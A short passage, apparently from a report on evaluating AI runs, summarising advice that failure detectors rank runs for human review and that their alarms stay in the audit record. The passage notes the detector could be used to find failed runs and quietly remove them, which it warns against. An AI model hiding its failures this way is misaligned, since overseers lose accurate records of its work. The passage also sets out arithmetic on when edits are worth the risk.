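| 10 | 6 | 99 | 0.06 |

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. They also want the alarms to stay in the audit record, because someone could use the same detector to find failed runs and quietly remove them.

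The decision rule also becomes stricter as the team improves, because there are more correct answers to lose and fewer failures to repair. If the shop passed 95 of its 100 questions, an edit that breaks 5% of correct answers would break 4.75 on average and could repair at most 5 failures. Even if the edit could repair all 5, the editor would have to be 95% sure that it had identified the faulty component.
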